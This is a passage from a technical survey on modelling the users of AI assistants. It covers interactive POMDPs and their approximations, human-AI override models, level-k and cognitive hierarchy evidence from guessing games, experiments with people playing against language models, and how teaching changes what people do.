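$$b_i'(s', b_j', \hat m_j) \propto \sum_{a_j} O_i(o_i \mid s', a_i, a_j)\, \hat b_i(s', b_j', \hat m_j \mid a_j).$$

The update sums over $a_j$ because $i$ may not see what $j$ did. If $j$ also models $i$, then $U_j$ contains another update of the same kind, one level down.

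### The tiger game

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the framework with a two-player version of a standard POMDP problem. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and a prize is behind the other. At each step, a player can open the left door, open the right door or listen. The reward is 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. A player who listens hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. She also hears a creak from the left, a creak from the right or silence, which indicates with 90% accuracy which door, if any, the other player has opened. When either player opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side for the next step.

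One player's actions affect the other's payoff only indirectly, because opening a door makes all earlier growls useless as evidence of where the tiger is. With one step left, a player should open a door only if she is at least 90% sure that the tiger is behind the other one, since at 90% the expected payoff of opening is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 100 = -1$, the same as listening.

Suppose that neither player knows where the tiger is, and that $i$ knows this about $j$. It follows that $j$ will listen. After hearing a growl, $j$ will believe with probability either 0.85 or 0.15 that the tiger is on the left, depending on which side the growl came from. If $i$ also listens, and hears a growl from the left and no creak, its belief changes as follows:

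| Tiger | $j$'s probability for left | Prediction by $i$ | After $i$'s observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

Adding the first two rows gives a probability of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, the same as for someone playing alone. Adding the first and third rows gives a probability of 0.745 that $j$ thinks the tiger is more likely to be on the left. The growl $i$ heard is therefore also evidence about what $j$ heard, and so about which door $j$ may open later.

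Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared this kind of player with one who treats $j$ as noise. In the noise model, $j$ opens each door with probability 0.1 and listens with probability 0.8 at every step. These figures are reasonable when one step is left. If $i$ has no idea what $j$ believes, it can treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and $j$ opens a door only in the top or bottom tenth of that range. The two approaches are therefore worth exactly the same at that point.

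With two steps to go, the I-POMDP has a higher value because $i$ knows that $j$ also has a limited number of steps left and will act differently on the last one. With three steps, the advantage grows because $i$ can also use what it has inferred about $j$'s beliefs. After listening once and hearing a growl from the left with no creak, $i$ predicts that $j$ will open the left door with probability 0.009, listen with probability 0.966 and open the right door with probability 0.025. The noise model still gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

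The better prediction makes the next growl more useful. Suppose a player is 85% sure that the tiger is on the left and then hears a second growl from the left. This example ignores the creaks to keep the arithmetic simple. Under the noise model, there was a 20% chance that the tiger moved between the growls, so her confidence rises only to 95.3% and opening the right door is worth 4.8. Under the I-POMDP's prediction, that chance was 3.4%, so her confidence rises to 96.7% and opening the door is worth 6.4.

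The policies also differ. An I-POMDP player $i$ that starts out fairly sure where the tiger is will largely discard that belief if it listens and hears a creak. The creak suggests that $j$ has just reset the game and will not open a door in the next two steps. Two growls from the same side are then enough for $i$ to open the other door, even if that contradicts its initial belief.

### What can change and what stays fixed

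The belief update carries the frame $\hat m_j$ over unchanged, so the I-POMDP cannot represent a listener whose taste in music changes, or who becomes careless when tired, unless the designer adds taste or tiredness to the physical state. It can still represent a listener who gradually learns what the dismiss button does.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also assume that one agent's actions do not directly change the other's model, which they call the model non-manipulability assumption. This rules out "mind control", but an agent can still influence the other's beliefs indirectly by changing what it observes. An assistant in this framework could inform, reassure or mislead its user by choosing what she sees, but it could not make her want something else. Under a related assumption, neither agent can observe the other's model directly, so $i$ has to infer what $j$ believes from what $j$ does.

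Once a designer has specified $j$'s frame and starting belief, $j$'s behaviour is a fixed function of what $j$ observes, so drawing a type before the interaction is still drawing a policy with memory. The I-POMDP adds a theory of where such policies come from, so the designer doesn't have to guess them or copy them from data. It also adds a variable for what the person expects of the assistant before the assistant has done anything. This lets it represent the person in the paperclip example, whose opening move depends on which assistant she expects to face.

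However, the framework does not tie these expectations to the assistant the designer deploys, so the designer has to put whatever users already know about that assistant into the prior by hand. A designer who uses the same prior to compare two assistants is still assuming that people would approach both the same way.

### Levels and their cost

If $j$'s belief covers $i$'s beliefs, which cover $j$'s beliefs, and so on forever, the update and the solution can be computed only in the limit. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore also define a version that stops at a finite level. A level-0 agent solves an ordinary POMDP that treats the other agent's actions as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and about level-0 models of the other agent. A level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 models, and so on. An agent at any finite level may fail to predict one that reasons more deeply,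 as the section on self-reference discusses.

The finite version keeps several convenient properties of POMDPs. For example, the standard solution method, which repeatedly improves an estimate of each belief's value, still converges to a single answer. But if an agent considers $M$ models at each level, solving a level-$l$ I-POMDP requires solving on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs. With 100 models, that means about 10,000 POMDPs at level 2 and a million at level 3, and solving even one POMDP over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-hard.

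Even writing down a level-2 belief is difficult. In the tiger game, a level-0 belief is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. A level-1 belief is a pair of curves over that number, one for each position of the tiger. A level-2 belief is a distribution over such pairs of curves, and because the curves can have any shape, describing them may take any number of parameters. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014, originally 2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, prove that no computable belief at level 2 or above can assign a probability to every possible belief at the level below. A designer therefore has to restrict the beliefs the other agent might hold before the problem is well defined.

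### Approximations

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz approximate the update with a particle filter, which represents a probability distribution by a finite sample. Each particle pairs a physical state with a type of $j$, and from level 2 up, the belief inside that type is itself a set of particles. For each particle, the program solves $j$'s problem to find an action, then makes a copy for each observation $j$ might then make. It weights the copies by how well they fit $i$'s own observation and resamples to return to the original number of particles.

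In the tiger game with 500 particles, one update took 0.15 seconds at level 1, compared with 22 seconds for a method that used a regular grid of points. At level 2, the times were 2 minutes 23 seconds and almost 35 minutes. A modern machine would be much faster than the early-2000s desktop computer used for these tests, but the ratio between the levels comes from the method. With $N$ particles at each level and one other agent, the number of models to solve still grows as $N^l$, so 500 particles can mean 250,000 models at level 2. The guarantees on accuracy are also weak. For a three-step tiger game with 1,000 particles, the largest observed loss was 2.76, while the bound was 77.57. The analysis gives no useful bound for level 2 and above, where a slight error in $j$'s belief can lead $i$ to predict the wrong action.

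*Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions* (Hoang and Low, 2013) reduces computation much more by simplifying the model of $j$. Its method, I-POMDP Lite, assumes that $j$ sees the full physical state and believes that everyone else does too. $j$'s policy then depends only on that state, so the planner can compute the policy in advance and needs beliefs only about the physical world. In a competitive game with 10 states, I-POMDP Lite took 24 seconds to plan 10 steps ahead, while a leading I-POMDP method took 177 seconds to plan two steps ahead and ran out of memory at three.

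I-POMDP Lite, the faster method, also scored higher. Against an opponent that saw the state only partly, as the I-POMDP's model specified, it earned 17.4 on average and the I-POMDP earned 13.3, because planning further ahead outweighed its less accurate model of the opponent. Against an opponent that saw everything, it earned 24.7 while the I-POMDP lost 37.9. The second comparison favours I-POMDP Lite, whose assumption about the opponent was exactly right, but it also shows how badly a planner can do when its elaborate model of the other agent's beliefs is wrong. Hoang and Low also prove that the loss from their method grows at most linearly with the error in the predicted policy.

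For assistance, though, I-POMDP Lite loses what made the I-POMDP attractive, because its predicted policy cannot represent a user who is learning what her assistant can do. The planner fills in this policy, $\hat\pi_j(a_j \mid s)$, as a table before the interaction and never revises it. The policy comes from a theory of reasoning rather than from recordings, but it is still fixed.

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, let part of the model keep learning. They sort agents by how many steps they think ahead. Level-0 agents act at random or by a simple rule, and each higher level best-responds to those below it. The planner starts with a guess at the average level and revises it after each round. If the prior has parameters $a$ and $b$, and the other agent plays at levels $k_1, \dots, k_m$ over $m$ rounds, the new estimate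 is

$$\frac{a + k_1 + \dots + k_m}{b + m}.$$

With $a = b = 2$, the estimate starts at 1. After three rounds at levels 2, 2 and 1, it rises to 1.4. The number of decision problems grows only linearly with the highest level considered, because each is an ordinary MDP.

Zhu and colleagues have yet to test the framework in experiments. It obtains this saving as I-POMDP Lite does, by making behaviour within each level depend only on the physical state. In the version where agents allow for several lower levels at once, the planner also scores each action as if it will know the other agent's level from the next step onward. An assistant that planned this way would never see a reason to ask a question or try something out to learn how its user thinks.

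Jha, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, kept the nested beliefs but reduced the number of hypotheses to check. They trained a neural network at each level to predict which goals are likely given what an agent has done so far. A conventional planner was then used to weigh those goals by how well they explain the behaviour. In one of their tests, Alice wants to put two particular blocks together on a grid, and Bob wants either to help or to hinder her without knowing which two. To infer Bob's goal, an observer has to work out what Bob thinks Alice is doing. The method was about as accurate with 6 combinations of goals as exact inference was with all 90.

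On its own, the network guessed Alice's goal correctly only about 17% of the time, but that was enough because the planner discarded its bad suggestions. In a second test, with cars at a crossroads, the method did nearly as well with 9 hypotheses as with 72, and it could predict when a driver would honk because she had realised that another driver had not seen her. Jha and colleagues generated all of this behaviour with planners of the kind the method assumes, so the results show that the method approximates an I-POMDP well, but not how well an I-POMDP describes people. They tested the method only up to level 2.

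### Models of a person working with an AI

A Bayesian best-response model is closely related to the I-POMDP. One agent treats the other as a machine with hidden internal states, a rule for updating them and a policy that depends on them. Planning a best response to that machine is a POMDP. If the other agent models the first in the same way, the models nest as before. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, stop the nesting by giving each side a simple model of the other. A centaur here is a human and an AI acting as one decision-maker. The assistant proposes an action, and the human either lets it happen or makes the effort to override it.

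Their human is optimistic about the assistant: she assumes that from the next step on, it will do whatever she would have done. She therefore compares the proposed action only with her own favourite, and overrides if

$$V(b_H) - Q(b_H, a^A) > c_H,$$

where $V$ is the value she sees in acting as she thinks best, $Q$ the value of accepting the proposal once and then acting as she thinks best, and $c_H$ the cost of overriding. The assistant does not know $c_H$ or how she values things, and infers both from what she overrides.

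In one simulation, the assistant is a self-driving car taking a passenger to a vegan restaurant, as she asked. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop, and when she is close to it she will take the wheel and stop there, which she will later regret. A detour avoids the shop but is two steps longer. If the penalty for overriding the assistant is very small, she always overrides it and it can't help her. If the penalty is large, the assistant can drive straight past the shop. If the penalty is moderate, the assistant first tries the direct route, gets overridden, and then learns to take the detour, which she accepts. In another simulation, the assistant rather than the person has the wrong model of the world, and it learns to do better from the person's overrides.

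Çelikok and colleagues point out that the assistant and the human can also disagree because they hold different beliefs after the same observations. Suppose a rover is collecting rocks and can test their quality from a distance. The assistant knows the sensor is good, but the human thinks it is poor. After one reading, the assistant is confident that a rock is worth collecting, but the human has hardly changed her mind, so she overrides the assistant. The assistant could repeat the measurement until she is convinced, but this may take longer than driving up to every rock.

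The human in these simulations can change her beliefs about rocks and restaurants, but not her view of the assistant. Even after ten disagreements, she expects it to agree with her on the next step. This fixed view makes the assistant's problem tractable, but it leaves out users whose trust in the assistant changes over time.

Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) model this missing part in *What Do You Think I Think?* and test it with people. A person teaches a program a rule for sorting cards into two bins, such as red cards in the first, blue in the second, and green in either. After each card, the program comments on what it has understood, and the teacher stops when she thinks it has learned the rule. People tend to keep showing red and blue cards, which fit the rule, and neglect the cards that would rule out alternatives based on shape or number. They also tend to assume the program's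 comments are about the rule they have in mind. Both habits can give a teacher the wrong idea of what the program knows.

The program is a level-2 I-POMDP. It keeps several models of the teacher that have these biases to different degrees, and in each one it tracks what she thinks it has learned. When this differs enough from what it has learned, it tells her so. For example, it might say that she seems to want it to know that the rule concerns shape, but that the rule could still concern fill. Callaghan and colleagues avoid most of the computation by using the I-POMDP only to track beliefs. The program chooses its comments with a separate, simpler rule and never solves for the best policy.

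The analysis covered 30 people, each of whom taught the level-2 program and two others that did not model the teacher's beliefs. To keep the comparison fair, the other two programs could also make two comments at a time. One did so when the level-2 program would have, and the other did so at random. The level-2 program led people to choose significantly more informative cards, and they tended to find its comments more useful. This is evidence that tracking what a person thinks the assistant knows can help in practice, at least in a short task where the designers had a good idea of which mistakes people would make.

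### An assistance game at level 2

Jha and colleagues describe cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a special case of nested reasoning, and one can write an assistance game as a level-2 I-POMDP directly. Let the goal $\theta$ be part of the state, visible to the human and hidden from the assistant, and let both see everything else, including each other's actions. The model then has three layers:

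- The level-0 assistant solves the assistance POMDP from the first section. It reads the human's actions through a fixed policy, $\pi^H_0(a^H \mid s, \theta)$.
- The level-1 human knows her goal and has a belief, $b_H$, about which level-0 assistant she is dealing with and what it currently thinks she wants. She best-responds, so she may choose an action for what it will teach.
- The level-2 assistant has a belief about her goal, about $b_H$ and about her frame, $\hat m_H$.

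The assistant that the designer builds is the level-2 one. The level-0 assistant exists only in the human's head, or rather in the designer's model of it. After each step, the level-2 assistant updates its belief by

$$b_A'(\theta, b_H', \hat m_H) \propto \sum_{b_H} b_A(\theta, b_H, \hat m_H)\, P(a^H \mid s, \theta, b_H, \hat m_H)\, \mathbb{1}[b_H' = U_H(b_H, s, a^H, a^A)].$$

In the assistance POMDP, the corresponding likelihood was $\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, which was the same at every visit to a state. Now it also depends on $b_H$, which changes as the human watches the assistant. Because $U_H$ depends on $a^A$, the assistant can predict how its action will change what the human thinks the assistant believes, and therefore what she will do next.

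When the cook from the first section takes bread, a level-0 assistant puts the probability that she is making a sandwich at 0.6. A level-1 cook who wants soup, and knows that the assistant interprets her choices this way, would start with tomatoes to make her goal clear. Suppose a level-2 assistant thinks the cook is equally likely to be this level-1 cook or one who ignores the assistant, and that either would start with bread half the time when making a sandwich. It then expects a cook who wants soup to start with bread with probability 1/6 instead of 1/3, so seeing her take bread raises the probability of a sandwich to 0.75.

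To build such an assistant, a designer would have to supply:

1. a prior over goals and over human frames, including how well people plan and what mistakes they make;
2. a prior over what people believe about the assistant before they first use it;
3. a rule for how they revise that belief as they watch it act;
4. the policy $\pi^H_0$ through which people suppose the assistant reads them;
5. the number of levels, or a distribution over them.

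Ordinary usage logs help mainly with the first item. The second and third concern what people think, so a designer would need to ask people or run experiments like the card-sorting study. The fifth depends on evidence about how people reason, which the next section covers. The amount of computation required also limits what a designer can include. If the assistant considers 20 models of the human, and each of those includes 20 models of the assistant, there are 400 POMDPs to solve at the bottom level, 20 in the middle and one at the top. In a game with as many possible goals as the Minecraft one, the assistant would need some way to avoid considering each goal separately.

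The fourth item is the fixed human policy again, now in the human's model of the assistant rather than the assistant's model of the human. It is harder to measure there because a designer can record what people do but not what they think a machine expects them to do. The human in this model also never considers that the assistant might be reasoning at level 2. If users discover that the assistant picks up on hints and start to rely on this, their behaviour will no longer match the level-1 model, and the designer will need a third level to describe it.

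## Level-k reasoning: how many steps ahead people think

A designer who models the user as a nested reasoner has to decide how many levels to include. Behavioural economists have been measuring how many steps of reasoning people use since the 1990s, mostly by having them play short games for money and inferring their reasoning from their choices. They usually find one or two steps, sometimes three, but the number varies with the person, the game and the opponent she thinks she is facing.

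### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models

In a level-k model, a level-0 player chooses without thinking about the other players, usually by picking at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player best-responds to level-1 players, and so on. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, point out that level-0 players need not exist. Level 0 may only be how level-1 players imagine other people, and the estimated share of level-0 players in the population is usually zero or small.

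Level-k numbers are one higher than the equivalent I-POMDP levels. A level-0 agent in an I-POMDP treats the other agent as noise and solves the resulting decision problem, so it corresponds to a level-1 player in level-k reasoning.

The standard illustration is a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-1 player expects random guesses, which average 50, so she picks two thirds of that, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to pick 33.3, so she picks 22.2. A level-$k$ player guesses $50 \cdot (2/3)^k$, which approaches 0 as $k$ grows. Everyone choosing 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only her own.

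Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changed what players believe about each other. In their model, a player at level $k$ best-responds to a mixture of all the levels below her. The share of people at each level follows a Poisson distribution,

$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!},$$

where $\tau$ is the average number of steps. A level-$k$ player knows the relative sizes of the groups below her but thinks that nobody reasons as far as she does. She therefore believes that the share of level-$h$ players is

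$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)} \quad \text{for } h < k.$$

With $\tau = 1.5$, a level-2 player thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She expects an average of $0.4 \times 50 + 0.6 \times 33.3 = 40$ and guesses 26.7. The table leaves out the small effect of a player's own number on the average.

| Level | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess | Share of people if $\tau = 1.5$ |
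|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average | 22% |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33% |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 | 25% |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 | 13% |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 | 5% |
| very high | 0 | 22.3 | almost none |

The two models disagree most about players who think many steps ahead. In the level-k model, a level-10 player believes that everyone else is at level 9, so she guesses far too low and loses. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a player who thinks further ahead understands the group more accurately, and her guess approaches two thirds of the group's actual average. Since few people seem to go beyond level 3, the choice of model often makes little difference when predicting a crowd's guesses.

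### What people do in guessing games

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had groups of 15 to 18 people play for a prize of 20 Deutschmarks a round, about $13. In the four groups where the target was two thirds of the average, the average first guess was 36.7 and nobody chose 0. Nearly half of the guesses were close to 33 or 22, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or above. When the target was half the average, guesses in other groups shifted towards 25 and 12.5, as the theory predicts. The best guess in the two-thirds groups would have been about 25, so the level-2 players did well, and someone who had reasoned all the way to the equilibrium of 0 would have lost.

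Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each one. Guesses fell quickly, and in one group the average went from 37.7 to 3.2. Most of the fall came from people starting their reasoning at a lower number, and Nagel found little sign that they were learning to think further ahead. Measured from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common depth was two steps in every round. In the two-thirds groups, however, the share of guesses at three steps rose from 12% in the second round to 25% in the fourth. A policy drawn once can represent the falling guesses if it has memory, for example "multiply the last average by 4/9".

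A single guess is weak evidence of how someone reached it. Suppose a player notices that two thirds of the average can never exceed 66.7, rules out all higher numbers, and treats the rest as equally likely. She expects an average of 33.3 and guesses 22.2, the same as a level-2 player, but she reasoned differently and would behave differently in other games.

Giving each person several games helps to separate such explanations, but the answer still depends on which explanations the analyst considers. In *On Players Models of Other Players*, Stahl and Wilson (1995) had 48 people play 12 games with three options per player, and sorted them into five types. Their 1994 analysis of a closely related experiment had found many level-2 players. In 1995 they added a "worldly" type, who best-responds to a mixture of level-1 and equilibrium players, and then classified almost no one as level 2. The support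 condition matters here too, because people whose type the analyst has left out will be classified as whichever listed type resembles it most.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, designed 16 games to distinguish the types. Each player has her own range of allowed guesses and her own target, and earns more the closer her guess is to her target times her partner's guess. Suppose your range is 100 to 500 and your target is 0.7, while your partner's range is 300 to 900 and his target is 1.3. At level 1 you expect him to guess 600, the middle of his range, so you guess 420. At level 2 you expect him to guess 1.3 times the middle of your range, or 390, so you guess 273. At level 3 your guess rises to 382, and the equilibrium guess is 210. Someone who follows one of these rules through all 16 games produces a pattern of guesses that is unlikely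 to arise by chance.

Of the 88 people in the main experiment, 43 matched one rule's guesses almost to the unit in at least seven games. Twenty of them were at level 1, 12 at level 2 and three at level 3, while eight played the equilibrium. A fuller statistical analysis, which also used records of what people looked up on screen before guessing, reliably classified 55 of the 88. This is strong evidence that some people reason in steps, but more than a third of the participants had no clear type.

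The experiment also provides some evidence about why people stop so early. Another 148 people played against a computer and knew which rule it followed. After some training, a large majority could work out the best guesses against any of the rules, including the equilibrium, so most people can follow deeper reasoning with some help. Crawford and colleagues regard the evidence as inconclusive, but think people stop early mainly because they don't expect others to go further.

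### Differences between people, games and starting points

Camerer and colleagues estimated $\tau$ for 24 guessing-game data sets and found a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. The estimates were close to zero for community college students, 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. Raising the stakes from $1 to $4 per person per round roughly doubled the estimate, although only 14 people played for the higher amount.

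The estimates also vary by game. They fell to 0.1 or less when the winning fraction was above 1, which put the equilibrium at the top of the range. In games about whether to enter a crowded market, the median was 0.71, compared with 1.86 in Stahl and Wilson's games. Camerer and colleagues recommend 1.5 as a default for new games, which is reasonable for predicting a population but gives little information about one person.

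If each person had a stable level, measuring it in one game would help predict what she did in the next. Georganas, Healy and Weber tested this and found no correlation between people's estimated levels in two families of games. Many studies assume stability instead of testing it. For instance, *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta, 2000) estimated people's types by assuming that each person's type is drawn from a common distribution and stays the same for 18 games. An analysis that assumes a fixed policy in this way will assign a type even to someone who changes her approach from game to game.

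Given enough time, people can also deliberately use different kinds of reasoning for different games. In *How to Play 3x3-Games*, Selten, Abbink and colleagues (2000) had 36 economics students spend a semester writing programs to play any two-player game with three options each. The programs competed in five tournaments, with feedback after each one until the last. By the end, most students' programs looked for an equilibrium in which neither player randomises and played it if there was one. Otherwise, they often used a few steps of best responses, much like levels 1 to 3. It would make little sense to assign such a student a level without specifying the game.

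A more basic objection is that the analyst decides how a level-0 player behaves. A guess of 22 in the two-thirds game is two steps from 50 but only one step from 33, so nobody can count the steps without knowing where the player started. Random choice is a natural starting point when players pick numbers. In games with messages, modellers usually assume that a level-0 speaker tells the truth and a level-0 listener believes her. When the options have labels, a level-0 player may favour the ones that stand out.

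The freedom to choose how level 0 players behave makes it easy to fit a level-k model after the fact. In a hide-and-seek game, one player picks one of several labelled places and the other tries to find her. Crawford and Iriberri explained people's choices with a level 0 that favours conspicuous places. Wolff (2017) ran four experiments to measure which places people find conspicuous, and the model no longer explained the choices when it used any of these measurements. A modified version fitted the hide-and-seek data well but failed in a related game in which both players try to avoid picking the same place.

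In an assistance game, level 0 can be the policy that users think the assistant assumes they follow when it interprets their behavior. If the designer gets this policy wrong, every level above it changes too.

### Playing against language models

People adjust their reasoning to their opponents. In a 2012 experiment by Agranov and colleagues, people guessed lower against graduate students than against undergraduates. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) tested whether people also do this with language models. In April 2024, 72 students played a three-player version of the two-thirds game, first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude, for a prize of £3.

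The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models. Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by 18 points on average, while 38% guessed higher, by about 7 points. Most of the difference in the averages came from guesses of 0, whose share rose from 4% to 15%. Students who had shown strong strategic skill in other tasks were more likely to switch to 0. This suggests that a minority went straight to the equilibrium because they expected the models to play it, not that everyone thought one step further.

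Eleven students chose 0 against the language models. Six of them explained that a language model could reason its way to 0. Four others expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize, even though cooperation doesn't gain the group anything in this game. Users can therefore have beliefs about an AI system's motives as well as its intelligence, and a model of the user that varies only in how many steps ahead she thinks will leave out her beliefs about motives.

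The evidence is suggestive but not strong. Everyone played against people first, so some of the drop may come from having had more time to think about the game. Barak and Costa-Gomes checked this by leaving out the one session in which the comparison game against people came before any other game. The gap in the averages shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. Guesses of 0 were still three times as common against the models, but with only 54 people left, this difference also fell just short of statistical significance.

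The students who expected equilibrium play were wrong about these models. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and Claude 2 both chose 50, the typical level-0 number. Claude's stated reason was that 50 balanced the risk of guessing too high against the risk of guessing too low. The students' mistake didn't hurt their chances, because any number below 50 wins against two players who choose 50. Someone who guessed 0 would have won and could easily have taken the win as proof that she had understood her opponents.

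### How far language models reason

Those two models are long out of date, and researchers have since designed better tests. The standard guessing game cannot distinguish between high levels of reasoning, because their guesses are all close to 0. Rounded to whole numbers, levels 9 and 10 both choose 1. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) therefore uses one new game and three adapted ones in which players at different levels make different choices, and tests four language models up to a depth of 10. It also compares the number of steps in a model's written reasoning with the number its choice implies, because a model could describe four steps and then choose like a level-1 player.

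Language models may also judge their opponents by what kind of player they are. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) reports that models in the two-thirds game treat themselves as more rational than people. An assistant built on such a model might expect too little reasoning from its user, while the user expects a great deal from the assistant, as some of the students did from their opponents in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment.

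*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) distinguishes static players, who choose a level once and keep it, from dynamic players, whose level can change over the rounds of a game. It classes language-model agents as static and argues that human behaviour is dynamic. It also hypothesises that larger models reason more deeply, and that beyond some size they move towards equilibrium and away from the mistakes people make. If so, a more capable model could be a worse stand-in for a person. A model that keeps its level would also build the assumption of fixed depth into any test that used it as a stand-in.

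### What a human model should keep fixed

Two explanations of limited depth run through this research. Further steps take effort and skill, and they are pointless if the other player isn't expected to take them. One simple way to combine these is

$$k = \min\{\text{the most steps she can manage in this task},\; 1 + \text{the depth she expects of the other player}\}.$$

This sketch leaves out cooperation and assumes that she considers only one level for her opponent. But it shows why a level measured once may not last, since the first term changes with the task and the second changes with the opponent.

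Zhu, Pan and colleagues' planner, described in the section on interactive POMDPs, estimates the other agent's average level by weighting all past rounds equally. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 1 (with prior parameters $a = b = 2$) and meets a person who takes it for a random player. She plays at level 1 for ten rounds, so the estimate stays at 1. Then she learns that she is playing an advanced language model and switches to level 3. Three rounds later, the estimate is $(2 + 10 + 9)/(2 + 13) = 1.4$. It reaches 2 only after 12 rounds at the new level.

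A designer could let the person's depth of reasoning depend on the task and on her current beliefs about the assistant. Her rule for choosing a depth might then be stable enough to model as a hidden variable drawn once. But, as with an I-POMDP, the designer would still need a different prior over the person's expectations for each assistant.

There is also little evidence on how deeply people reason when they are being helped. Most of these measurements come from games in which players try to outguess each other, while a person with an assistant wants it to understand her. Signalling games, in which one player's choice reveals something she knows, are closer to assistance in this respect. Camerer and colleagues mention unpublished estimates of $\tau$ below 1 for these games, and suggest that working out what a choice reveals takes up memory that people would otherwise use for further steps.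 They also found that people sometimes reason further when asked what they expect others to do, so surveying users about the assistant could change the depth of reasoning being measured.

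## When the person teaches and the assistant misreads the lesson

A person may choose an action both to get something done and to help her assistant understand her. The same action can therefore be evidence for different goals, depending on whether she is teaching.

The earlier paperclips and staples example, from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is small enough to work out exactly how teaching changes what the person does. She makes two items, and the assistant then makes 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Let $\theta$ be the value to her of a paperclip and $1-\theta$ the value of a staple, and suppose the assistant initially treats every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. An expert, who considers only her own turn, would consider making one of each only if $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

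An assistant that expects an expert responds to two of a kind with 90 more, and to one of each with 50 of each. A person who knows this compares the totals over both turns:

- two paperclips: $2\theta + 90\theta = 92\theta$
- one of each: $1 + 50 = 51$
- two staples: $92(1-\theta)$

Making one of each is best when $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, so a teacher does this for about 11% of possible preferences.

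Misreading her does no harm in this game. The assistant concludes that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5, which is usually wrong, but it then chooses 50 of each, which is also the best reply to a teacher. Averaged over all preferences, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a clearer benefit from teaching in a simulated navigation task, where a person steers a robot around a grid and the robot then takes over from a random position. An expert drives to the most valuable spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else. A teacher visits other valuable areas too. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot did better after watching a teacher, even though it interpreted her route as an expert's.

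### Showing and doing

Real people also change what they do when they are teaching. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026, originally 2016), 60 people steered across a grid of coloured tiles to a goal, knowing which colours were safe and which lost them points. One group only had to score well. The other also earned the points that a second person would score on a different grid after watching them.

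The people in the second group walked on a greater variety of safe colours and revisited tiles 1.4 times on average, compared with 0.1 times in the first group. Both groups scored about the same. Even a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which does not account for teaching, learned the tile values better from the people who were teaching.

*Teaching is a Process* (2026) cites a consistent line of research finding that people training robots similarly use feedback to communicate what they want, rather than to reward what the robot has just done.

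Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate the resulting problem with an assistant trying to learn whether people may walk on the grass. The pavement is always allowed. A literal human acts only to get the task done, so if the grass is allowed too, she is equally likely to take either route. A pedagogic human also chooses her actions to teach the assistant, so she deliberately walks on the grass if it is allowed.

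Suppose the assistant starts with even odds that the grass is off limits, then sees her take the pavement. A literal assistant, which assumes she isn't teaching, raises the probability to 2/3. A pragmatic assistant, which assumes she is, becomes certain, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. The literal assistant learns too little if she is in fact teaching, and the pragmatic one is overconfident if she just happened to take the pavement.

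Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, compare this kind of inference to conversation. If a friend says she ate some of the pizza, you assume there is some left. Her statement would still be true if she had eaten all of it, but then she would have said so.

### A ceiling on what one action can tell

An assistant that learns too little can leave the person with no way to get what she wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this with a game in which a human and an assistant build a shape out of blocks. The game starts with two stacked blocks. The human adds a block, then the assistant adds the last one, and each can go on the side or on top. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks on the side, or a tall shape, which needs one on the side and one on top.

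Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect block costs 1. The joint rewards are

$$R_{\text{wide}} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad R_{\text{tall}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{bmatrix},$$

where the rows are the human's move, the columns are the assistant's, and side comes before top in both.

A literal human who wants the wide shape always adds a side block. If she wants the tall shape, she is equally likely to start with either block, since the order makes no difference. Let $b$ be the assistant's prior probability that she wants the wide shape. After she adds a side block, a literal assistant's probability for the wide shape is

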